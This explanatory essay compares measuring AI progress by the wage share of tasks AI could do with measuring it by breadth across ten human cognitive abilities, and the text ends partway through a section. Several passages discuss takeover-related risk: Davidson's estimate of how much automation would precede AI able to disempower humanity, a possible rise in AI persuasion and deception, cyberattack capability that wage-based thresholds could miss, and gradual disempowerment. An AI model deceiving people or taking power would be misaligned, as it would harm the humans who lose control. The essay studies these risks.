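# Measuring AI Capability by Wage Share of Tasks or by Cognitive Breadth

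## What the two approaches measure, and the terms they use

There are two main ways to express in one figure how close AI systems have come to human ability. The economic approach weights every paid task by the wages it earns and calculates what fraction of that work AI could do. The psychological approach rates a system on the range of human mental abilities, or on its combined results across many tests, regardless of what anyone pays for those abilities. Some safety researchers trust neither figure as a warning of danger and would rather test directly for the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

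In October 2025, two research groups published figures for AI capability that differ by a factor of nearly five but do not contradict each other, because they are fractions of different things. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) rated OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% on a scale of ten mental abilities, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. They say their definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI tools could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. A claim that AI is "halfway" to human level therefore means little unless the reader knows what it is half of. Both figures predate the current generation of models.

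### Tasks, wages and tests

An occupation is a kind of job, such as teaching, and a task is one piece of the work in it, such as grading homework. Most US studies take both from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The distinction matters because AI can often do part of a job. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

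The wage bill is the total pay for an occupation or task. If 1,000 bookkeepers earn $50,000 each, their wage bill is $50 million. If they spend a fifth of their time reconciling accounts, that task has a wage bill of $10 million. The wage share of tasks is the fraction of all wages that employers pay for tasks AI could do, whether or not anyone uses AI for them.

An AI system's wage-share score depends on the economy used to measure it. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *The Jagged Global Economy* that white-collar (office and knowledge) work accounts for 74.2% of the wage bill in the United States and 30.4% in India. An AI system that could do all white-collar work and nothing else would therefore score 74% in one country and 30% in the other. White-collar work makes up a smaller share of employment (61% in the United States and 14% in India) because it pays better than average.

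Researchers also use different standards for saying that AI "could do" a task. Many studies estimate task exposure, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) treats a task as exposed if a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes, at equivalent quality. That is a lower bar than doing the task alone, because if AI cuts an hour's work to 25 minutes, someone still has to work those 25 minutes. The rubric in *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) is stricter and requires that a leading language model with typical tools could perform the task to a professional standard. Among cognitive occupations, scores on that rubric have a correlation of 0.80 with an older, widely used set of time-saving ratings, so the two standards mostly agree on which jobs rank high. Chopra and colleagues go by whether software tools exist that a language model could use for a given skill. All of these measures are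 ratings of task descriptions or tools, not trials in which an AI system does the work and someone checks the result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule. It lets researchers compare systems on equal terms, though the problems may have little in common with any actual job.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable catastrophic harm, such as large-scale cyberattack, help with biological weapons, or runaway AI research. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno reserves the term for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges or fissile material, so the most important constraint remains. Cyberattacks have fewer physical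 constraints because the whole operation can take place online. The danger also depends on who has the model, since a state laboratory already has much of what a novice lacks. If this account is right, danger does not rise evenly with intelligence, so it is hard to infer from a general score.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must test further, add safeguards or stop. People choose where to set the threshold, and a prudent choice is some way below the level at which harm becomes feasible.

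### One formula, four sets of weights

Nearly all of these measures share a form:

score = sum over all items of (weight of item *i* × how well AI does item *i*)

The score is a weighted average of a system's performance on a set of items, which can be tasks, mental abilities or benchmarks. The weights add up to 1 and performance on each item runs from 0 to 100%, so the score does too. A system that performed at 50% on every item would score 50% under any weighting. Real systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder, an unevenness that researchers call jaggedness, so their scores depend heavily on the weights. All weightings of the same items agree when a system performs at 0% on every item or at 100% on every item, but between those points a system can be "halfway" under one weighting and not under another.

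Wages are one choice of weight. They underlie questions such as the researcher Tom Davidson's about how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Some economists use other weights. Murugan and colleagues average exposure across occupations, weighting each by the number of people in it. *Who Counts as Exposed?* weights the tasks within an occupation by their share of working time, because a simple average would count a task that someone does all day the same as one that comes up twice a year.

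The AGI (artificial general intelligence) score gives ten abilities equal weight, at 10% each. The list of abilities, but not the weighting, comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from decades of test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which predates the dispute about AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and argues that those decisions need to be disclosed. How to combine the ability scores is also a decision. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, some of which penalize a weak ability far more heavily. With one of these, the geometric mean, a zero on any ability makes the whole score zero.

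Weights can also come from the data. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI fits a single scale of ability to the results of many systems on many benchmarks. The effect is similar to a weighted average, although the model does not literally take one, because benchmarks that closely track the common pattern in the results have more influence on a system's position.

The remaining choice is to weight tasks by danger, putting all the weight on tasks such as breaking into networks or making pathogens. There is little reason to add these results together, because being useless to a bioweapons program does not make a system less dangerous to computer networks.

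### A toy economy

Suppose an economy pays 100 in wages: 60 for office work, 30 for software, 9.5 for care and 0.5 for security research (finding flaws in computer systems). System A does all the office work and nothing else. System B does half the software work and all the security research.

| | Share of wages | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Software | 30% | 0% | 50% |
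| Care | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Security research | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| **Score with wage weights** | | 60% | 15.5% |
| **Score with equal weights** | | 25% | 37.5% |
| **Score with all weight on security research** | | 0% | 100% |

A scores almost four times as high as B by wages, but only B can attack computer networks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Security research makes up so little of the wage bill that mastering it completely adds half a percentage point to a system's score, the same as learning to do 1/120 of the office work.

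Equal weights put B ahead only because security research has its own row. If it is counted as part of software, B does about 51% of the combined work (15.5 out of 30.5 in wages). With three rows instead of four, A then scores 33% and B 17%, while the wage scores don't change. B's lead therefore doesn't show that equal weights are better at detecting danger. An equal-weight score depends on how the list is drawn up, and anyone who wants it to reflect a particular danger has to make sure that danger is on the list.

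Two systems are too few to fit statistical weights. With enough systems, a fitted score would tend to rise with the danger, even without a security test, if systems that do well at software generally do well at security research too. The score would largely miss ability at security research if that ability varied independently of all others.

All the scores in the table also rest on the assumption that partial abilities add up. Murugan and colleagues note the objection that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare quite differently if the tasks in one form a chain, or if one task is a bottleneck for the others. A cyberattack is often such a chain, so a system that can do nine of its ten steps may achieve nothing alone but a great deal with a person who can do the tenth.

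### What AI could do, what people use it for, and what workers earn

The wage share of tasks measures what AI is able to do. It is easy to confuse with how much work people actually use AI for, and with the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers.

The gap between ability and use is large. Anthropic compared the two by occupation and found that AI could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, while actual use of Claude covered 33%. Both figures are inexact, because the feasibility ratings date from early 2023 and the usage figure leaves out other companies' models. They are also weighted by working time and employment, so they are not wage shares. Familiar reasons for a gap include legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the output. Authorizing drug refills, for example, is rated fully feasible, but Anthropic had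 not observed Claude doing it.

A national survey does not depend on one company's records. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked American workers, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, which of their main tasks they used generative AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but within most of them fewer than half of workers do. The exposure scores they tried explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical workers in particular used AI less than their jobs' exposure scores would predict, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules. Low use in an occupation often does not mean that AI cannot do the work.

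The labor share, the fraction of national income that workers receive, is even less closely tied to the wage share. Suppose national income is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. At the start of the year, AI can do tasks that earn 6 of the workers' 60, so the wage share is 10%. A company then releases a better model that can do tasks that earn 18, and the wage share triples to 30%. If no employer has changed anything yet, the labor share is still 60%. It also stays at 60% if employers adopt the model and income and pay both grow by a tenth, because workers then receive 66 out of 110.

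The US labor share fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) gives a range of 60% to 65% from the Second World War until early this century. But much of the fall came before modern AI. The chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. In the speech Reuters covered, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far. The figure also depends on the definition. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026, but it measures pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income.

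AI may still affect the labor share. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own predictions about AI capabilities and see the economy a model derives from them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that in the company's most extreme scenario, the labor share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030. In that scenario, AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work, mostly in place of people. Merely being able to do that work would not be enough to cause the drop.

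Adoption can distort the measure of ability. Suppose employers in the toy economy hand all the office work to system A, and pay for that work drops from 60 to 6 while other wages stay the same. The total wage bill falls from 100 to 46, and A's score falls from 60% to 13% (6 out of 46), although A does the same work as before. Anyone tracking AI by wage share over several years therefore has to fix the weights at a date before AI affected pay. Changes to the task list seem to matter less. *Execution and Evaluation* starts from the O*NET list of November 2021, and rebuilding the capability scores on the May 2026 list left the ranking of occupations almost unchanged.

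For safety, the problem in the toy economy matters most when someone has to set a threshold. A rule that required stronger safeguards at a wage share of 20% would apply to A, the office assistant, but not to B, which can break into networks. This counts against the rule only if real systems are as lopsided as B. If abilities tend to rise together, a system that is good at attacking networks will also be good at much ordinary work, and either broad measure might give adequate warning. Evidence from actual models is needed to determine which measure better predicts dangerous capabilities, and on which systems and kinds of work the two diverge. The answers bear on whether a developer or government should let each measure trigger safeguards, and at what level, or use it only to decide when to run more direct tests.

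## The case for wage share

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the best-known definition of advanced AI in terms of work. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes tools that only help people work faster and systems that only match human performance. The charter leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or pay, and gives no reason for using paid work as the yardstick. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a definition closer to cognitive breadth, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on AGI and more on the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

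One reason to prefer wages is that they reflect what people want done. Someone who designs an intelligence test has to decide how much arithmetic should count against memory. With wage weights, millions of employers and customers determine how much each task counts. Wages are an imperfect measure of value, since parents who look after their own children earn nothing for it. A wage also depends on how many other people can do the work, so some essential jobs pay badly.

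A wage-based measure should also be harder to game. A developer can raise a model's score on a popular benchmark by training it on similar questions, without making it much more useful. That is harder across thousands of different tasks whose buyers stop paying when the work is poor. This argument is strongest for tests on real paid projects, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Most estimates of wage share rely on task ratings, which give developers nothing to train for but also don't prove that AI can do the work.

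The clearest advantage of wage share is that economists can use it. Their models of growth and automation take the share of tasks that machines can do as an input, and they have no input for a score of 57% on ten mental abilities. Anyone who wants to know how AI might affect output, investment or the position of workers therefore needs some estimate of that share.

### How researchers estimate exposure

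Most recent estimates build on a rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks from O*NET by whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. Tasks are rated E1 if the model alone could do this, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 otherwise. The usual exposure score counts each E1 task as 1, each E2 task as one half and each E0 task as 0. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an exposure of (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 40%.

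On this rubric, a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of US tasks, and a model with added software could do so for between 47% and 56%. The raters had in mind an early system that could read about 2,000 words of text and could not see images or use other programs. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) points out that the human annotators also mostly rated generic activities without knowing the occupation. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handling cash and an online merchant confirming orders by email.

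Other researchers use human abilities to link AI to jobs. Edward Felten and colleagues link what AI can do to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Songül Tolan and colleagues match AI benchmarks to workers' tasks through the cognitive abilities each requires. Both methods use much the same inputs as measures of cognitive breadth, but weight each ability according to the content of jobs. The drawback is that an occupation can look exposed because it demands a lot of reasoning, even if it also requires manual work or a license. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga make this criticism of Felten's index, which has no term for physical or legal barriers.

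Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the 2023 ratings with evidence of what people use AI for. Their measure counts a task only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. They then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by working time. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The measure has some of the same faults as the 2023 ratings. If the raters judged that AI could not help with a task, it scores zero even when people use Claude for it, though such tasks make up only 3% of observed use.

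Exposure predicts some outcomes. Murugan and colleagues found that a country whose exposure is 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 has about twelve times as much Claude use per working-age person. Within the United States, the government's forecast of job growth is 0.6 points lower for each extra 10 percentage points of Anthropic's observed exposure, but the 2023 ratings alone show no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, though hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into exposed jobs seems to have slowed. Slow growth in an exposed occupation may have nothing to do with AI. *Execution and Evaluation* finds that employment in office occupations weighted toward producing work rather than judging it has lagged in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022.

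### How far the answer depends on the method

*Who Counts as Exposed?* repeated the 2023 exercise with seven newer models and an updated rubric, then varied the choices in how the measure is built. The most important choice was how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or with the ability to interpret images. The 2023 raters put 41% of tasks in this group, while the newer models put only 12% to 24% there. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 50% at each level of credit.

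| Credit for these tasks | 2023 ratings | New index | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 ratings can yield 5.5 million exposed workers or 74.1 million, depending on the credit chosen. The newer index counts more exposed workers than the old ratings when the credit is zero and fewer when it is full, so the direction of the change also depends on that choice. *Who Counts as Exposed?* treats the choice as a value judgment that no data can settle. That seems right for retraining policy, where it matters how far ahead one wants to plan. For a measure of AI capability, someone could at least build the software for a sample of tasks and test it.

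Scores for individual occupations also changed a lot. In the version fitted to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Exposure fell by about half in the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.177 to 0.086, but by only 16% in the highest-paid fifth, from 0.498 to 0.418. A wage-weighted total would therefore have changed less than a simple count of workers, because higher-paid workers earn most of the wages.

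Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga attribute the disagreements to single scores that combine separate obstacles. Their CDR taxonomy rates each piece of work on cognitive complexity, deployment difficulty (how much physical sensing or handling it needs) and regulatory restrictions. For example, it separates diagnosing a faulty heating system, which takes judgment but no physical work, from repairing it, which takes manual skill but little judgment. Three language models rated 23,850 pieces of work. The main result is that 40.2% of US labor time goes to work that is within AI's cognitive reach, is purely digital and faces no professional or legal barrier.

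The 40.2% figure is a share of time, weighted by employment, so it is not a wage share. It also depends on where "cognitive reach" ends. If AI could only follow set procedures, the share would be 16.2%. Adding tasks that need judgment in context raises it to 40.2%. The models' ratings differed most at the line between those two levels of complexity. Ignoring regulation raises the share to 44.7%. Counting work that also requires sensing or moving around, but no handling of objects, raises it to 50.5%.

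Purely digital work, at every level of difficulty, takes up 48.9% of US labor time. Suppose an AI system outperformed people at all of this work but did nothing else. It would fall just short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter if that work is measured in hours, but it would probably qualify if the measure is pay, since desk work pays better than average.

Pay may also bias the ratings. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that language models tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in prestigious jobs, and had to instruct them to treat a surgeon's dictation of notes as only dictation. Prestigious jobs are usually well paid, so this bias would make a wage share too low. A comparison by Martha Gimbel and colleagues, cited in the CDR paper, found that seven leading exposure measures agree least about the occupations they rate as most exposed. Those occupations would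 count most toward a threshold.

### From exposed wages to economic growth

The simplest way to get from a wage share to growth is multiplication. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first appeared in 2024, relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity for the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks represent, times the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu's calculation has four factors:

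| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | about 20% | the 2023 exposure ratings |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | a study of computer vision |
| Saving in labor costs on each task | about 27% | randomized experiments |
| Labor's share of the cost of a task | about 53% | industry data |

The first two give 4.6% of the economy, and the last two give a cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade. Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks where it is easy to tell good work from bad, and AI may save less on other tasks.

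The second factor is the easiest to dispute. The 23% comes from work on computer vision, where a company must buy cameras and custom hardware before it saves anything. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga object that adding AI to purely digital work costs little more than paying for access to a model. Removing the factor raises the gain from 0.66% to about 2.9%. If the exposed share is also 40% instead of 20%, the gain is 5.7%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework but used newer inputs and a different cut-off, under which a job is exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

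Even if economists agreed on the wage share, they could still disagree widely about productivity growth. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of an Anthropic estimate from January 2026. Both cover 18% to 20% of the wage bill, but Anthropic estimated 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, while Acemoglu's total is less than 0.1 points a year. Anthropic's figure is for output per worker and Acemoglu's is for output relative to all inputs, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Anthropic measured the share by what workers already use Claude for, so it saw no need to ask whether using Claude was worth the cost. Its estimate fell to between 0.7 and 1.2 points a year after it allowed for failed tasks and new bottlenecks.

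*contra acemoglu on ai* raises a different objection. It argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones. The formula describes a one-time saving on existing tasks and has no term for AI that helps invent new products or better AI. If AI can do much of that work, the gain could be far larger.

### From automation to faster research

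*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, presents a model centered on the feedback from AI to its own development. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The forecasts date from a time when Davidson estimated that AI could automate less than 1% of these tasks. They are now of historical interest, but the reasoning shows how a wage share can be useful in ways a test score can't.

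Davidson counted AI as able to perform a task "readily" if adapting the workflow would be profitable and an organization that made it a priority could finish adapting it within a year. To automate the task, the world would also need enough computing power to run a replacement for every person doing it. Cognitive tasks include whatever the brain does in a manual job, such as a plumber's visual inspection of a leak. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. The 20% starting point was somewhat arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the economy might already be changing beyond recognition.

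Davidson then estimated how much harder it would be to reach 100%, using a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

The central guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, although anything from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. If human effort alone increased effective compute about threefold each year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A more careful simulation that included extra bottlenecks gave twelve years.

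Feedback cut the estimate again, from twelve years to five. In the model, AI that does more of the economy's work attracts more investment in chips and training, and it also does part of the research. In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it would do 20% to 40% of those in AI research. That would make research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and the effect would grow as AI took over more work. Running the model many times with different inputs, and allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work, brought the median to about three years.

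Davidson's personal estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies an online version of the model, gives a median of 3.6 years, and a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work.

On this view, the wage share indicates how close AI is to being able to disempower humanity. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it reached that point. That would leave a wide margin measured in work, but perhaps only a year or two in time. Davidson acknowledged that the model cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, though these abilities may rise along with what it does predict.

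Critics found a problem in the model's code, which calculates how hard it is to automate the first 5% or 10% of tasks from the gap between 20% and 100% automation. Suppose someone concludes that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much effective compute as Davidson thought, but that 20% automation is no harder than before. The formula then makes the first 5% of tasks about twelve times easier to automate, although nothing about those tasks has changed. In a test of this kind, AI reached 6% automation about two and a half years sooner. Investors in the simulation recognise AI's potential at 6%, so the extra money also arrived sooner. An early warning would have to come from these low percentages, which here depend on an arbitrary formula.

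Another criticism is that one of Davidson's conclusions from the model may not hold in reality. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower climb from 20% to 100% means full automation arrives earlier. This follows inside the model, where a user can change one input and leave the rest alone. In reality, the same obstacle may affect several inputs at once. If a shortage of good training data holds up automation beyond 20%, it may also discourage investors and make AI less useful to researchers, and full automation would then come later.

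Davidson also gave a reason to doubt that 20% automation means that 100% is near. Humanity may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most of them worked in agriculture, using methods that are far from able to do everything. On a measure weighted by the wages of 1700, farm machinery would score like an advanced AI. Fixing the weights at an early date therefore has the drawback of measuring long-run progress against jobs that few people still do.

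Newer growth models have not narrowed the range of opinion. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga contrast two from 2026. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating 13% of the work in every sector is enough to make growth accelerate continually. In Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's model, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the total gain to about 4% of output by 2040.

### Work as a source of power

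The best safety argument for tracking the wage share concerns bargaining power. Workers can strike, quit or emigrate, and governments need their taxes and cooperation. This gives ordinary people some influence over employers and rulers even where they have few formal rights. An employer that could hand the work to AI has less to fear from a strike, even if it never does. People may therefore lose influence as soon as AI can do their jobs, before any change appears in AI use or in the labor share.

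*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens, and people's loss of influence in one area can cause losses in another. For instance, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and by the time people notice how much influence they have lost, they may be unable to win it back.

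*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the economics of the end point. It assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Energy production and logistics are plausible examples. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary, and growth can continue without it. In the model, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work, because human labor is in fixed supply and would otherwise limit growth.

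From then on, the cost of computing limits wages. If $30 worth of computing can do an hour of someone's work, no employer will pay more than $30 for it. Wages stay above zero because computing power is still scarce, but they stop rising with output. Restrepo shows that labor's share of income can be no higher than

human work in units of computing power / (computing power + human work in the same units)

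The labor share approaches zero because its numerator stays fixed while computing power grows. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, whereas in the model "we would not be missed".

The same model contains a partial reply, which is that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there. This argument fails if people have to compete with AI for another scarce resource, such as land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of those too. Even if the argument holds, it concerns only income, and people with good wages but no leverage depend on others to let them keep what they have. Ownership and votes might protect them, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or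 treating computing power as a public resource. Retired people already have political influence without doing paid work, although they live in countries that still depend on workers.

A second reply is that some work will stay human. *Execution and Evaluation* assumes that people will keep some of the checking and approving of results, because the law or their employers will hold a person responsible. If so, the last people in the chain may gain power as AI advances. In Restrepo's model, too, workers can earn large premiums for a while if they do bottleneck tasks that AI cannot yet do. A wage share of 90% might therefore leave the remaining workers in a stronger position than before, and they might lose most of their leverage only with the last few percent. The wage share would then be a poor guide to how much power people had lost, even if it accurately measured how much work AI could do.

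The amount of computing power also matters. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and that of a human brain at 10^15 or more, so eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. If AI learned to do every job tomorrow but needed as much computing power as a brain, the wage share of tasks would be 100%, yet the ceiling on the labor share would still be above 99%. The ceiling would fall to half once computing power had grown 8,000-fold, or sooner if AI did the work more efficiently than a brain. Davidson's stricter definition avoids much of this problem because it requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing a task, a requirement that exposure ratings lack.

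Wages can also be a poor measure of whose work matters for power. Restrepo lists policing and national security among the likely bottlenecks. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its citizens. Replacing them with machines would remove that protection but barely change the wage share, because these jobs make up only a small part of the wage bill.

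## The case for cognitive breadth

A wage reflects more than the difficulty of the work. If a government doubles pharmacists' pay by limiting their number, an AI system that can do their work gets a higher wage-share score, even though the system hasn't changed. People who prefer to measure cognitive breadth object that economic figures mix ability with prices, regulation and how quickly companies adopt new tools, all of which a list of mental abilities leaves out.

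Hendrycks and colleagues note that the iPhone can earn billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They are objecting to a definition of AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. The objection is much weaker against the wage share of tasks. A phone does few jobs by itself, so it would score close to zero, and the score does not depend on how widely a system is adopted. Prices affect the score only through the wage weights.

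A list of abilities also shows what a system lacks. If AI can do 40% of paid work, that figure doesn't show what holds it back on the other 60%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted GPT-5's weaknesses by the kind of research needed to fix them. They expected ordinary engineering to fix most, including poor visual reasoning and hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence). Only the ability to keep learning from new experience seemed to need a breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja, who also co-authored the AGI score, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

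### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

CHC theory came out of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory arranges abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top and reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. The second level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Each of these covers several narrow abilities, such as working out a hidden rule or remembering the gist of a story. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme.

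Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the scheme into ten abilities worth 10 points each. A score of 100 represents an adult who has mastered all ten, a higher standard than a college degree.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
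| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and retaining it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
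| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognizing speech, speaking naturally, following rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's earlier total of 58% included 5 points for working memory, but the scores for the parts of working memory add up to 4.

The definition describes tasks and gives examples instead of setting a fixed exam, and anyone can try the tasks on a system by hand or use the best benchmark available at the time. One reasoning task is to sort cards by a rule that the system must infer from feedback on each attempt. A memory task is to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Because testers can change the questions, a developer gains little by training a model on the published examples. The drawback is that two careful testers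 may reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that people will issue their own estimates.

Scores on individual abilities are often more informative than the totals. GPT-5 earned 4 points for memory retrieval, all for producing ideas and words fluently. It earned none of the 4 points available for avoiding hallucination. Khoja and Hiscott report that it hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, while Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for a model from the year before and 88.9% for the average person.

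Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage because they stopped learning when their training ended and carried nothing over from one session to the next. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long record of earlier work to read, or by letting it search files. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They think rereading a record takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last weeks, and they suggest that real long-term memory might involve continual changes to the model itself.

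### A human checklist for machines

Psychologists grouped these abilities by how test scores vary among people, and machines' abilities may not vary in the same way. The grouping matters because a tester can try only a few puzzles. People who do well on some reasoning puzzles tend to do well on others, so a tester can use a few to estimate how someone would do on the rest. A machine with uneven abilities might pass those few and fail others.

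Psychologists measure reasoning with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of images. Most of the points the models lost on the images therefore seem to be due to perception rather than reasoning.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that intelligence is a real underlying property at all. They found that the models with the best scores on abstract puzzles were often not the ones whose answers people preferred. They would measure generality instead:

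generality of a model = its average performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q

In one analogy, three engineers each try to build a robot that can play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second trains one only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general athletic ability behind all the sports and finds none that suits them all. Breadth is therefore a sensible goal even if general athletic ability does not exist.

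This argument works better against IQ scores for machines than against a checklist. A checklist can compare a machine's memory, reasoning and vision with a person's without assuming that a single trait explains the results. Dhar and colleagues also need someone to choose Q, which amounts to choosing weights. If Q follows wages, their measure of generality becomes a wage share.

The objection does weaken the inference from a few test items to a whole ability, so a tester needs more varied items for a machine than for a person. A checklist of human abilities also leaves out any that only machines have. Researchers can use factor analysis of benchmark results to investigate a separate question, whether the scores of AI models have a structure of their own.

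### Equal weights and hidden zeros

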